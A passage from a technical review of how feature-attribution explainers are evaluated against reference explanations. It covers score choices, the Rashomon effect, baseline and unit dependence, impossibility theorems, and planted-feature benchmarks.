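The similarity runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If the correct amounts are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for steps 4 to 6 and zero elsewhere, the similarity is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.45, compared with 0.30 for a flat attribution that gives every step 0.1. Mass accuracy would still be 0.55, because it ignores how the reference divides the importance within the event.

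The Kullback–Leibler divergence, from information theory, measures how poorly the attribution predicts the reference distribution. Leaving out a small constant, it is

Σⱼ gⱼ log(gⱼ / aⱼ)

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.86 for the example and 1.35 for the flat attribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a small constant ε to the denominator so that a single zero attribution inside the reference doesn't make the divergence infinite. The choice of ε can matter a lot. If step 6 had zero attribution, its term alone would be about 2.0 with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 4.3 with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

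### Choices hidden in a score

Intersection over union requires a rule for choosing S. A common rule scales the heatmap so that its highest value is 1 and keeps everything above a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps steps 4, 5 and 7 and gives an intersection over union of 0.50. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only step 4 and a threshold of 0.1 keeps nine steps, and both give 0.33.

Papers handle the choice of threshold differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) replaces the single threshold with nineteen, from 0.05 to 0.95, and takes the area under the resulting curve. In the example, the average over those thresholds is 0.42. *RadPRISM* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on validation images and applies the best one to the test images. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*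 (2026), which concerns disturbances in electrical power, selects exactly as many time steps as the disturbance lasts. This makes the comparison between explainers fair, but it removes any penalty for highlighting far too much or too little.

The score also depends on how negative attributions are handled. If step 7 had −0.20 instead of 0.20, mass accuracy would be 0.55 with absolute values, 0.69 with negative values set to zero, and 0.92 with signed values. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses absolute values on the grounds that the test concerns where the explainer places importance, not its direction. That is reasonable for finding an event, but not for finding the evidence in favour of one class.

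Scaling can change a score even when it leaves the order of the features alone. Adding 0.05 to every attribution lowers mass accuracy from 0.55 to 0.47. Intersection over union also has a version without a threshold:

Σⱼ min(aⱼ, Gⱼ) / Σⱼ max(aⱼ, Gⱼ)

where Gⱼ is 1 inside the reference and 0 outside. With the attributions as they stand it gives 0.16, and after scaling the highest one to 1 it gives 0.41. Extreme values are a related problem, since one very bright pixel can dominate the total. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), the researchers therefore capped attributions at the 99.9th percentile before scoring medical images.

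How ties are handled also affects the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a pointing-game hit if any pixel tied for the maximum lies inside the object, so a completely flat heatmap would score a hit on every image.

The size of the reference has a larger effect. Suppose another annotator places the event at steps 3 to 7, as could easily happen when its edges are unclear. The explanation is the same, but most of the scores change:

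| Score | Range | Reference 4–6 | Chance | Reference 3–7 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 or 1 per signal | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 to 1.00, depending on ties | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union, top three steps | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
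| Hausdorff distance, top three steps | 0 upwards, lower is better | 1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.3 |

Whether agreement has improved can depend on how we correct for chance. Mass accuracy falls from 1.83 to 1.60 times the chance level, but the share of the distance between chance and a perfect score that it covers rises from 36% to 60%. Both corrections are defensible, so a paper should state the chance level next to the score.

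Object size can also change how explainers rank. Arras and colleagues tested explainers on computer-generated scenes in which the reference was an object. Among correct predictions, Integrated Gradients had a mean rank accuracy of 0.53. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers by a sharper gradient-based one, had 0.52. When they counted only cases where the object covered more than 1,000 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM scored higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.65 for Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation rose only from 0.72 to 0.73.

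The chance level may need measuring. Shuffling pixels assumes that an uninformative heatmap has no structure, but many networks produce heatmaps in blocks. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, instead generates random maps and thresholds them in the same way as the real ones. Their average overlap with the expert-traced heart chamber was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose chambers occupy less of the grid. Someone comparing the two groups' raw scores could mistake this difference in chance level for a difference between the models.

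Researchers must also choose the shape of the reference. A mask follows the outline of an object, a box includes background in its corners, and a point marks only one location. A heatmap that traces the edge of a tumour could score well against an outline of the tumour but badly against a point at its centre.

Readers can't tell from a score's name which of these choices were made. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses "attribution mass ratio" for two quantities, only one of which has a known answer, and warns readers not to compare them.

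### How much the choices change the ranking

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied several of these choices together. They trained one classifier on each of four datasets: 1,400 images of simple shapes, 1,400 three-dimensional volumes containing solids such as spheres and pyramids, 6,000 brain scans and 1,110 chest CT scans. They made four references from the mask of each object or lesion: the filled region, its outline, a box and a small marker near the centre.

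Karagoz and colleagues scored four explainers against each reference: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM, the coarse heatmap that Guided Grad-CAM combines with a sharper one. The scores were intersection over union, the pointing game, mass accuracy and the Hausdorff distance. Each had a soft version that uses the sizes of the attributions and a hard version that uses only the locations of the highest ones, usually the top 10%. Because the scores have different scales, they standardised them before averaging. For each reference, the four explainers' averages add up to zero, so they measure how each explainer did relative to the other three.

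The explainer with the highest average changed often:

| Dataset | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Integrated Gradients; Guided Grad-CAM for outlines | Integrated Gradients for regions and points; Grad-CAM for boxes; Guided Grad-CAM for outlines |
| Three-dimensional solids | Integrated Gradients; Grad-CAM for points | Grad-CAM; Guided Grad-CAM for outlines |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM for all four references | Grad-CAM for all four references |
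| Chest CT scans | Gradient for all four references | Gradient; Grad-CAM for points |

Switching from soft to hard scores changed which method ranked first in nine of the sixteen combinations of dataset and reference. On the simple shapes, three different methods ranked first under hard scores, depending on the reference. Rankings also varied by dataset. The gradient came last on the simple shapes under every reference and both kinds of score, but first on the chest scans in seven of eight cases.

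Chance variation between test images probably explains little of this on the first three datasets, because the results hardly changed when Karagoz and colleagues resampled the images 1,000 times. The chest results are less certain, since only 50 of the test scans had annotations. Each dataset had one classifier, so it is also unclear how much retraining would change the order.

Karagoz and colleagues mainly wanted to know which reference suits each explainer. They compared the rankings of the four references under soft and hard scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.67 for the simple shapes, 0.42 for the solids and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans, where the best reference changed for three of the four explainers. They also varied the hard threshold from the top 1% of the heatmap to all of it. The pointing game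 was stable, intersection over union and mass accuracy were moderately sensitive, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive.

They recommend using several kinds of score, in both soft and hard versions, and reporting how the results change with the threshold. This is good advice. They also recommend matching the score to the explainer, such as overlap with a region for compact heatmaps and the pointing game or mass accuracy for scattered ones. This is a poor way to compare explainers, because each one would get the test that suits it best, though it may help describe what a heatmap looks like.

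It would be better to choose the score to suit the purpose, before looking at any results. A technician who will inspect only one moment in a recording needs the top-ranked moment to be right, so the pointing game is suitable. A surgeon planning where to cut would care about the distance between the explanation's boundary and the reference boundary.

### Whether a higher score helps people

Even with a suitable score, we still need to know how large a difference in it must be before a reader benefits. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant looked at line graphs with a heatmap on top and predicted whether an AI would assign each graph to class A or class B.

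Every graph was a random walk of 200 time steps with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The added shape lasted 30 steps and could appear anywhere. Since the random walk had bumps of about the same size, participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap showed only the location, so they still had to work out what the shape meant.

Baer and colleagues set the AI's answer equal to the true class instead of using a trained model. This made the reference correct about both the data and the supposed model, so they could control exactly how correct each explanation was. One group saw heatmaps centred on the added shape, and the other three saw heatmaps shifted sideways to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of it. The researchers added the same kind of noise in every group to make the heatmaps look realistic. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted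 the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the added shape | Intersection over union before noise | Mean share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.74 | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.38 | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with the fully correct heatmaps, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and both differences were statistically significant. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy at 70% had little room left to fall, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more at 55%.

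A randomly placed highlight would achieve an overlap of 15% on average, so an explainer that scores 55% would easily pass a test against chance. But the people who used these heatmaps did hardly better than guessing. If an improved explainer raised the overlap to 70%, a paper could report a large gain that made no detectable difference to these readers.

One possible reason is that a shifted highlight shows only part of the shape. The first half of a peak and the second half of a valley both look like a rising line, so a participant who sees mostly one half may not be able to tell the classes apart. If so, the result depends on the type of error, because a heatmap that covered the whole peak and a few unrelated steps might have the same agreement score and be much easier to use. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the less accurate heatmaps misled people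 or just didn't help them.

Fully correct heatmaps didn't help everyone either. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of the 23 could name the peaks or valleys that determined the class. Some of the other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas when asked for the rule, which suggests they never connected the heatmap with the line underneath.

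Earlier studies of image explanations also found no clear relationship between correctness scores and human performance, but participants could often recognise the object for themselves. Baer and colleagues prevented this by using abstract signals, and they varied correctness while keeping the heatmap style fixed. Their evidence on whether correctness matters is therefore stronger, although it comes from a single artificial task that most people finished in about twelve minutes.

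Asking people whether they understand would not be a good substitute for testing them. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, but so did 40% of the group at 70% overlap and 37% of the group at 55% overlap, where no participant predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly.

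## Why most predictions have no single correct attribution

In the X-ray example, suppose that every pneumonia film comes from the hospital that watermarks its films, and every healthy film from a hospital that doesn't. Let a be 1 if the lungs are cloudy and 0 if they are clear, and let b be 1 if the film has the watermark and 0 if it doesn't. In these data a always equals b, and either one predicts the label perfectly. A classifier trained on these films might output a, b, or some combination of the two.

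We may have no correct attribution for a film classifier's predictions for two reasons. Suppose each film has two binary features, a and b. If the classifier's output always equals a, or always equals b, a correct explanation exists, but the films and labels don't reveal it, so someone has to examine the classifier. If the classifier outputs 1 whenever a or b is 1, even someone who knows everything about it can't state how much each feature mattered without choosing a convention.

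### Equally accurate models that use different features

The classifiers that output a and b agree on every film in the data. By the model standard, the reference explanation is the lungs for the first and the watermark for the second. We can tell which classifier we have by erasing the watermark from a pneumonia film, because the first classifier's output stays at 1 and the second's falls to 0. The same experiment takes more work on a real network, which may use a little of many overlapping features, but the missing information is still a fact about the model.

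The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001 and named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much such models can differ in their dependence on a feature. One of its simulations, with 300 data points and two features, identifies the accurate classifiers that depend least and most on a feature. All other accurate classifiers fall between these two. If even the lowest dependence is high, every accurate model of that type must use the feature. If the lowest dependence is near zero, as it would be for the watermark, we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it uses the feature.

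Ordinary training can produce models with different attributions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100 on five datasets. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which units were randomly switched off during training, one at a time or all together. On small pictures of clothing, the networks averaged about 93% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The researchers then compared the highest-ranked features in pairs of near-best networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in these features.

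Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently. Two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different gradients.

The differences can be larger between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026), a single-author preprint, used 24 datasets to compare SHAP values for pairs of models that predicted the same labels. The rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. Agreement was higher between two tree-based models than between a tree-based model and a linear one. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average, regardless of the other features, but a tree can give education more weight for applicants with long experience.

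These pairs agreed on labels, which is weak agreement because a model that estimates the risk of default at 51% predicts the same label as one that estimates it at 99%. Exact SHAP values depend only on the function and the data, so two models with equal outputs on every possible input would have equal SHAP values. The preprint's result therefore reflects differences between the models that don't appear in their labels.

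In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a trade-off between correctness and stability for rankings of features over a whole dataset. Suppose income and debt are interchangeable in the data. For every good model that relies more on income, an equally good one relies more on debt. A ranking that correctly describes each model must change when retraining switches between them, so it can be stable only if it leaves the two features tied. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

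One remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and report ties between features. The average is stable, but it describes the training procedure rather than the model in use. If a bank's model turned down an applicant because of debt, the average would wrongly show income as equally important.

According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. This seriously limits what a scientist can learn about pneumonia from a classifier. It matters less to the applicant, because that member made the decision. Because an explanation describes a particular model, it might also help people choose between models in the set, a use that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) considers.

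### When either feature is enough

The classifier that outputs 1 if a or b is 1 outputs 1 for a film with both cloudy lungs (a = 1) and a watermark (b = 1). Occlusion measures how much the output changes when one feature is set to its baseline, here 0. Erasing the watermark leaves the output at 1 because the lungs are still cloudy, and clearing the lungs leaves it at 1 because the watermark is still there. Occlusion therefore gives the attribution (0, 0).

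Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders in which the two features can be added. The first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets (1 + 0)/2, and the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

One could also start from a film with neither feature and add one at a time. Either addition raises the output by 1, which gives (1, 1). The table compares these results with those for a classifier that outputs 1 only if both features are present:

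| Calculation | a or b | a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the film (occlusion) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Add one feature to the baseline | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Average over both orders (Shapley values) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

All three rows are correct. Removal tests whether a feature was necessary for the output, and addition tests whether it was sufficient. Shapley values divide the output between the features. They are (1/2, 1/2) for both classifiers, so someone who sees only these values can't tell whether erasing the watermark would change the diagnosis.

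Occlusion does answer that question, but its zeros apply only to this film. The classifier would still label every healthy patient at that hospital as having pneumonia because of the watermark, which an auditor could miss by taking the zeros to mean that the classifier ignores it. The zeros also make some agreement scores useless, such as relevance mass accuracy, which divides by the total attribution and is therefore undefined here.

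Inputs often contain redundant evidence. A hostile film review may contain both "terrible" and "awful", neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and engineers often install more than one sensor for the same quantity. An annotator who marks "terrible" as the reason for a negative label has chosen one sufficient word, and an explainer that highlights "awful" may be equally correct.

### Changing the baseline

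For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the contribution of feature j measured from a baseline zⱼ is

wⱼ (xⱼ − zⱼ)

Let a and b now be ordinary numbers, and take f = 3a + b at (2, 5). With a baseline of (0, 0), their contributions are 6 and 5. With a baseline of (1, 1), they are 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and 1 × (5 − 1) = 4, so b now contributes more than a. The total falls from 11 to 7 because the model outputs 4 at the new baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0), a contributes nothing.

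A feature's attribution can change with the baseline, even when the model and input stay the same, because each baseline corresponds to a different comparison. People often have one comparison in mind without stating it. Suppose a model gives higher credit scores to applicants with higher incomes, and an applicant earns $30,000. Their income raises their score relative to someone who earns nothing, but lowers it relative to an average applicant who earns $50,000. A rejected applicant who asks why other people got loans would probably want the comparison with the average applicant.

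Koenen and Wright saw the attributions for their trained network shift when they replaced a baseline of zeros with the average value of each feature. They point out that a feature with a high score under one baseline can become irrelevant under another.

Images are a more extreme case. Integrated Gradients often uses a black image as its baseline, so every black pixel equals its baseline and gets a score of zero, even if the model recognises a black cat by its colour. With a white baseline, the same pixels could get the highest scores.

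### Changing the unit

The attribution also depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the film has a watermark or if any of nine patches of lung is cloudy, and all ten features are present. Only the first feature added changes the output, and each of the ten comes first equally often, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the nine patches together get 0.9.

If we treat the lungs as a single feature, the two features each get 1/2. The watermark's share rises from 1/10 to 1/2, although the classifier, film, explainer and baseline are the same. This would not happen in a model that only adds up the effects of its features, because a group's score would equal the sum of its members' scores.

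In a photograph of a bird, covering one pixel of the head will rarely change the model's output much, but covering the whole head may change it a lot. Occluding one pixel at a time can therefore produce an almost blank map, while occluding one body part at a time can single out the head. Both maps are correct for the units they cover. The unit to cover should depend on how someone plans to use the explanation. An engineer deciding whether to remove a watermark needs a score for the whole watermark, not for each of its pixels.

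### The impossibility theorems

Fixing the baseline and the unit gives each explainer a definite output, but people usually want to know something else, such as what would happen if a feature increased. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most popular explainers can be no better than guessing for such questions.

The theorems apply to explainers with two properties. An explainer is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output over the baseline:

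Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is a draw from the baseline, which can be a single point or a whole dataset. An explainer is linear if it treats separate effects separately. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the score of feature j must be the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, under mild conditions. Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake.

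The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine each behaviour the user wants to tell apart near the input with almost any piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this condition. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and one training example there is enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that under these conditions, for every local behaviour g and every number φ, the class contains a model that behaves like g near the input and for which the feature's score is φ.

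It follows that no rule can reliably read the behaviour from the score. Suppose the rule has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let its specificity be the probability that it answers "rises" for a rising model, and its sensitivity the probability that it answers "falls" for a falling one, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

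and tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Three small models show why most predictions have no single correct attribution. Each model has one feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is linear between the points in the table and keeps the same slope beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
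| B | 3 | 6 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B both get a score of 2, although raising the feature near the input increases the output of A and decreases that of B. Models A and C are identical from 0.5 upwards but get scores with opposite signs. Changing the output at the baseline can produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near the input. Linearity extends this to many features, because one can build such a function for each feature and add them up.

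A positive score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorems don't show that the scores are wrong, since the outputs of A and B are 2 higher at the input than at the baseline.

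The theorems concern the worst model in a class, so the scores might still be a good guide for the models that training produces in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this first on very simple models of the form f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. The sign of a complete and linear score failed to match the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test inputs, they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on the altered copies to see whether the output was higher on average when the feature rose, and whether it varied unusually strongly.

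SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no explainer did well on images. The test favoured local explainers because it used small changes to one feature, and the gradient measures the effect of such changes. It was still a fair test of how people use SHAP, since they often interpret its scores as measuring the same thing. The poor results on images may be partly because each feature was a single pixel.

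The gradient is reliable for a small enough change to the input, but that change may have to be very small. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider a linear function with tiny, steep ripples that hardly alter the output but determine the gradient at any single point. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that remain possible once the prediction is known. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

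By this definition, gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if we know that the model is simple, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties or provide explanations that they can show are valid throughout a region around the input.

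### Asking the model directly

In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues got the right answers by running the networks on altered inputs, and they recommend the same approach to users. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can try n random values within the range of interest and look for a change in the output. If the model is insensitive, no trial will show a change, so there are no false alarms. If the output somewhere changes by at least ε, the probability of detecting this is, by their formula,

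1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a change in output of 1%, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the sensitivity. Five trials succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting sensitivity with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs. This is practical for a small classifier but could take a lot of compute for a large one. Detecting sensitivity also requires a value for L, which is often unknown for a trained network.

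Direct questions have definite answers in the "a or b" example too. Erasing the watermark would not change the diagnosis, and the watermark alone would be enough to produce it. We can establish both facts by running the classifier twice, without a rule for dividing credit between the watermark and the lungs. We still have to decide what replaces the watermark when we erase it.

### One explainer as the reference for another

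When researchers have no reference explanation, they sometimes use another explainer's output as one. DFKI lists nineteen papers that compare explainers with one another. Several use Shapley values as the reference, usually estimated with SHAP, because of their theoretical grounding. For heatmaps, researchers have also used occlusion as the reference.

Such a comparison measures agreement with a convention. In the "a or b" example, occlusion and Shapley values are both correct, yet each would score badly if judged against the other. An explainer can even score worse for being more useful. The gradient is the right choice for someone who wants to know which way to move the feature in model B, but it has the opposite sign to the SHAP value.

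The comparison is also circular with some explainers. Haufe and colleagues note that the paper that introduced LIME doesn't define which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm's output becomes the definition of importance. By that definition, LIME is always correct and any method that differs from it is wrong. DFKI also cites a warning by Kumar and others that using one explainer to validate another can pass on biases they share.

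Another explainer's output is a valid reference if it is the quantity one wants to compute. For example, ten features form only 1,024 feature sets, so one can compute the exact Shapley values and use them to test KernelSHAP's approximation. Any difference is an error in KernelSHAP's estimates, provided both calculations use the same baseline and the same rule for absent features.

It is also legitimate to call Shapley values correct when someone has stated a question that they answer. A bank might want to give each feature a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, with equal shares for interchangeable features. Shapley values are then correct because the bank has chosen the conditions that define them.

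Additive models are the easiest case. Koenen and Wright mention a benchmark that generates data from sums of simple functions and uses Shapley values as ground truth. There, a feature's Shapley value is its own function's value minus that function's average, so anyone who knows the functions can check it directly. Using the average as the baseline is still a convention. In other cases, a paper should report the result as similarity to SHAP, not accuracy.

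### Errors under every convention

Some attributions are wrong under every convention. Suppose f = 3a + b receives a third input c, such as the serial number of the application, and ignores it. The gradient for c is zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients, also gives c zero. Occlusion gives it zero because replacing c doesn't change the output, and its Shapley value is zero because c adds nothing in any order. These scores are zero for any input and baseline, and for any choice of unit that keeps c separate from a and b. An explainer that gives c a score of 5 is therefore wrong about the model, whether we choose (6, 5) or (3, 4) for a and b.

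The version of SHAP that takes correlations into account seems to be an exception. In the earlier X-ray example, where a always equals b and the classifier outputs a, knowing that a film has the watermark is enough to predict an output of 1. This version therefore divides the credit equally between the lungs and the watermark, even though the classifier ignores the watermark. The result describes the model and the data together, which can be useful, but it doesn't describe what the model itself computes. The most common implementation of SHAP fills in absent features without regard to those present, and it gives the watermark zero credit.

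Under this rule, a substantial score for an ignored feature is always an error, but a score of zero for a feature that the model uses may be correct, as occlusion's zeros are in the "a or b" example. The rule depends on whether the model uses a feature, not on whether the feature is informative about the target, so a suppressor variable that the model uses does not count as ignored. To be fair to explainers with different conventions, a test should therefore measure the attribution that falls on ignored features, and penalise only with caution an explainer that omits features the model uses or ranks them differently.

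To apply the rule, we have to know that the model ignores the feature, either by building the model so that the feature cannot affect the output or by varying the feature across many different inputs and seeing no effect. It isn't enough that the feature is irrelevant to the task, because a trained model may still use it, as the linear classifiers did in the simulations without a signal. Changing the feature in only one input isn't enough either, since that test would wrongly suggest that the "a or b" classifier ignores the watermark.

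## Building tasks whose correct explanation is known

When no reference explanation exists, researchers can build a task that has one. Some put the only useful information in a known part of the input. Others draw objects made of separate parts and remove the parts one at a time. Others use a model simple enough that they can calculate what each feature contributes.

### Planted features

A classifier may ignore a planted feature even if it correlates with the label, as one could ignore the watermark in the X-ray example, so planting a feature isn't enough to create a reference explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) ruled out this possibility by first making the original content of the images useless for predicting the label.

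They begin with the labels, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and p* is 50%. Each image is then altered according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark only to the positive images. The watermark predicts the new labels perfectly, so a classifier that scores above p* on new images must be using it.

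A classifier that ignored the watermark could beat the bound by luck, but not by much. If labels were assigned by coin toss, it would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more of 200 test images right, and about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting 190 or more right.

The reference has to include places where a planted feature is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A classifier can label an image negative because the bottom watermark is there or because the top one isn't, so an explainer that highlights the empty top edge may be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the reference as every pixel that any of the manipulations could have changed, whatever the image's class. Here, that means both edges. If a watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle, the reference is the whole rectangle.

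Earlier researchers had planted features without changing the labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) put dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the class, and argued that a correct attribution should highlight only the background because a network could reach high accuracy from it. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it did well on the background alone, the animal alone, and both together, so its accuracy didn't show that it wasn't using the animal. Yang and Kim (2019) expected attributions for a background classifier to be high on a foreground object that correlated with the label, but such a classifier could be perfectly accurate without using the object. The 2019 and 2020 studies also overlooked the information left by a missing object. Cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the remaining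 background still shows which animal was there.

### What explainers found in the planted regions

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and formed pairs of species that are hard to tell apart. They set r to 0.5 and used five manipulations that could plausibly occur in a real dataset: blurring the edges of the picture, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and printing a watermark. They trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species and one manipulation, and 70% of these exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images.

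For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the planted region. None of the five explainers (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A flat heatmap would have scored 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since they date from 2021 and cover a single type of network.

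When the planted feature was a watermark, SHAP's score rose with accuracy during training, as it should when a network comes to depend on the watermark more. Other combinations of explainer and manipulation showed a weak trend or none. SHAP also did better when the watermark was larger, but people can find large watermarks themselves and need explainers mainly for artefacts that are hard to see.

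The explainers often identified the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for a watermark and outputs "negative" by default when it doesn't detect one. LIME can cover a watermark and measure the change in output, but it can't add one to an image that lacks it. A heatmap for a negative prediction may therefore highlight parts of the bird that didn't affect the prediction.

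Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar asymmetry inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a second network to decompose its activity into 32,768 features and compared pairs of sentences that differed by a known change in sentiment. When the change added sentiment, attributions identified the affected features fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79. When it removed sentiment, the area was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

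### Partly informative labels

If r is above 0.5, the original content of the images is informative again, and an accurate network may use both that content and the planted feature. The reference then has to be a range. Zhou and colleagues derived one from Shapley values with two players, the planted region M and the rest of the image O, and with accuracy as the winnings. Let a(S) be the network's accuracy when only S is available. With nothing available, it is 0.5. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with M, whether or not it also has O, and at most r with O alone. The value of M is

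½ [a(M) − a(∅)] + ½ [a(M ∪ O) − a(O)] ≥ ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − r)

The two players' values add up to 0.5, so M's share is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, at least 70% of the attribution should fall in the planted region.

Across 120 networks with r between 0.5 and 1, SHAP's attribution to watermarks clearly fell as r rose. Its attribution to the other manipulations showed no clear fall, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the results at r = 0.5, because the range depends on the Shapley convention. That convention divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides the output for a single image.

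### A gap in the guarantee

The accuracy bound proves that a network uses the planted region. Pixels outside the region can be suppressor variables, though, so the bound doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' further conclusion that nothing outside it can contribute to the high accuracy.

In the dimmed-centre task, some photographs are dark to begin with, so a network can judge more reliably whether the centre was dimmed if it compares the centre with the border. An explainer that assigned part of the attribution to the border would be right about such a network but would still lose points. This problem affects watermarks much less, because a network can recognise printed text from the pixels inside the region. SHAP's better results on watermarks may be partly due to a more accurate reference.

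### Planted words

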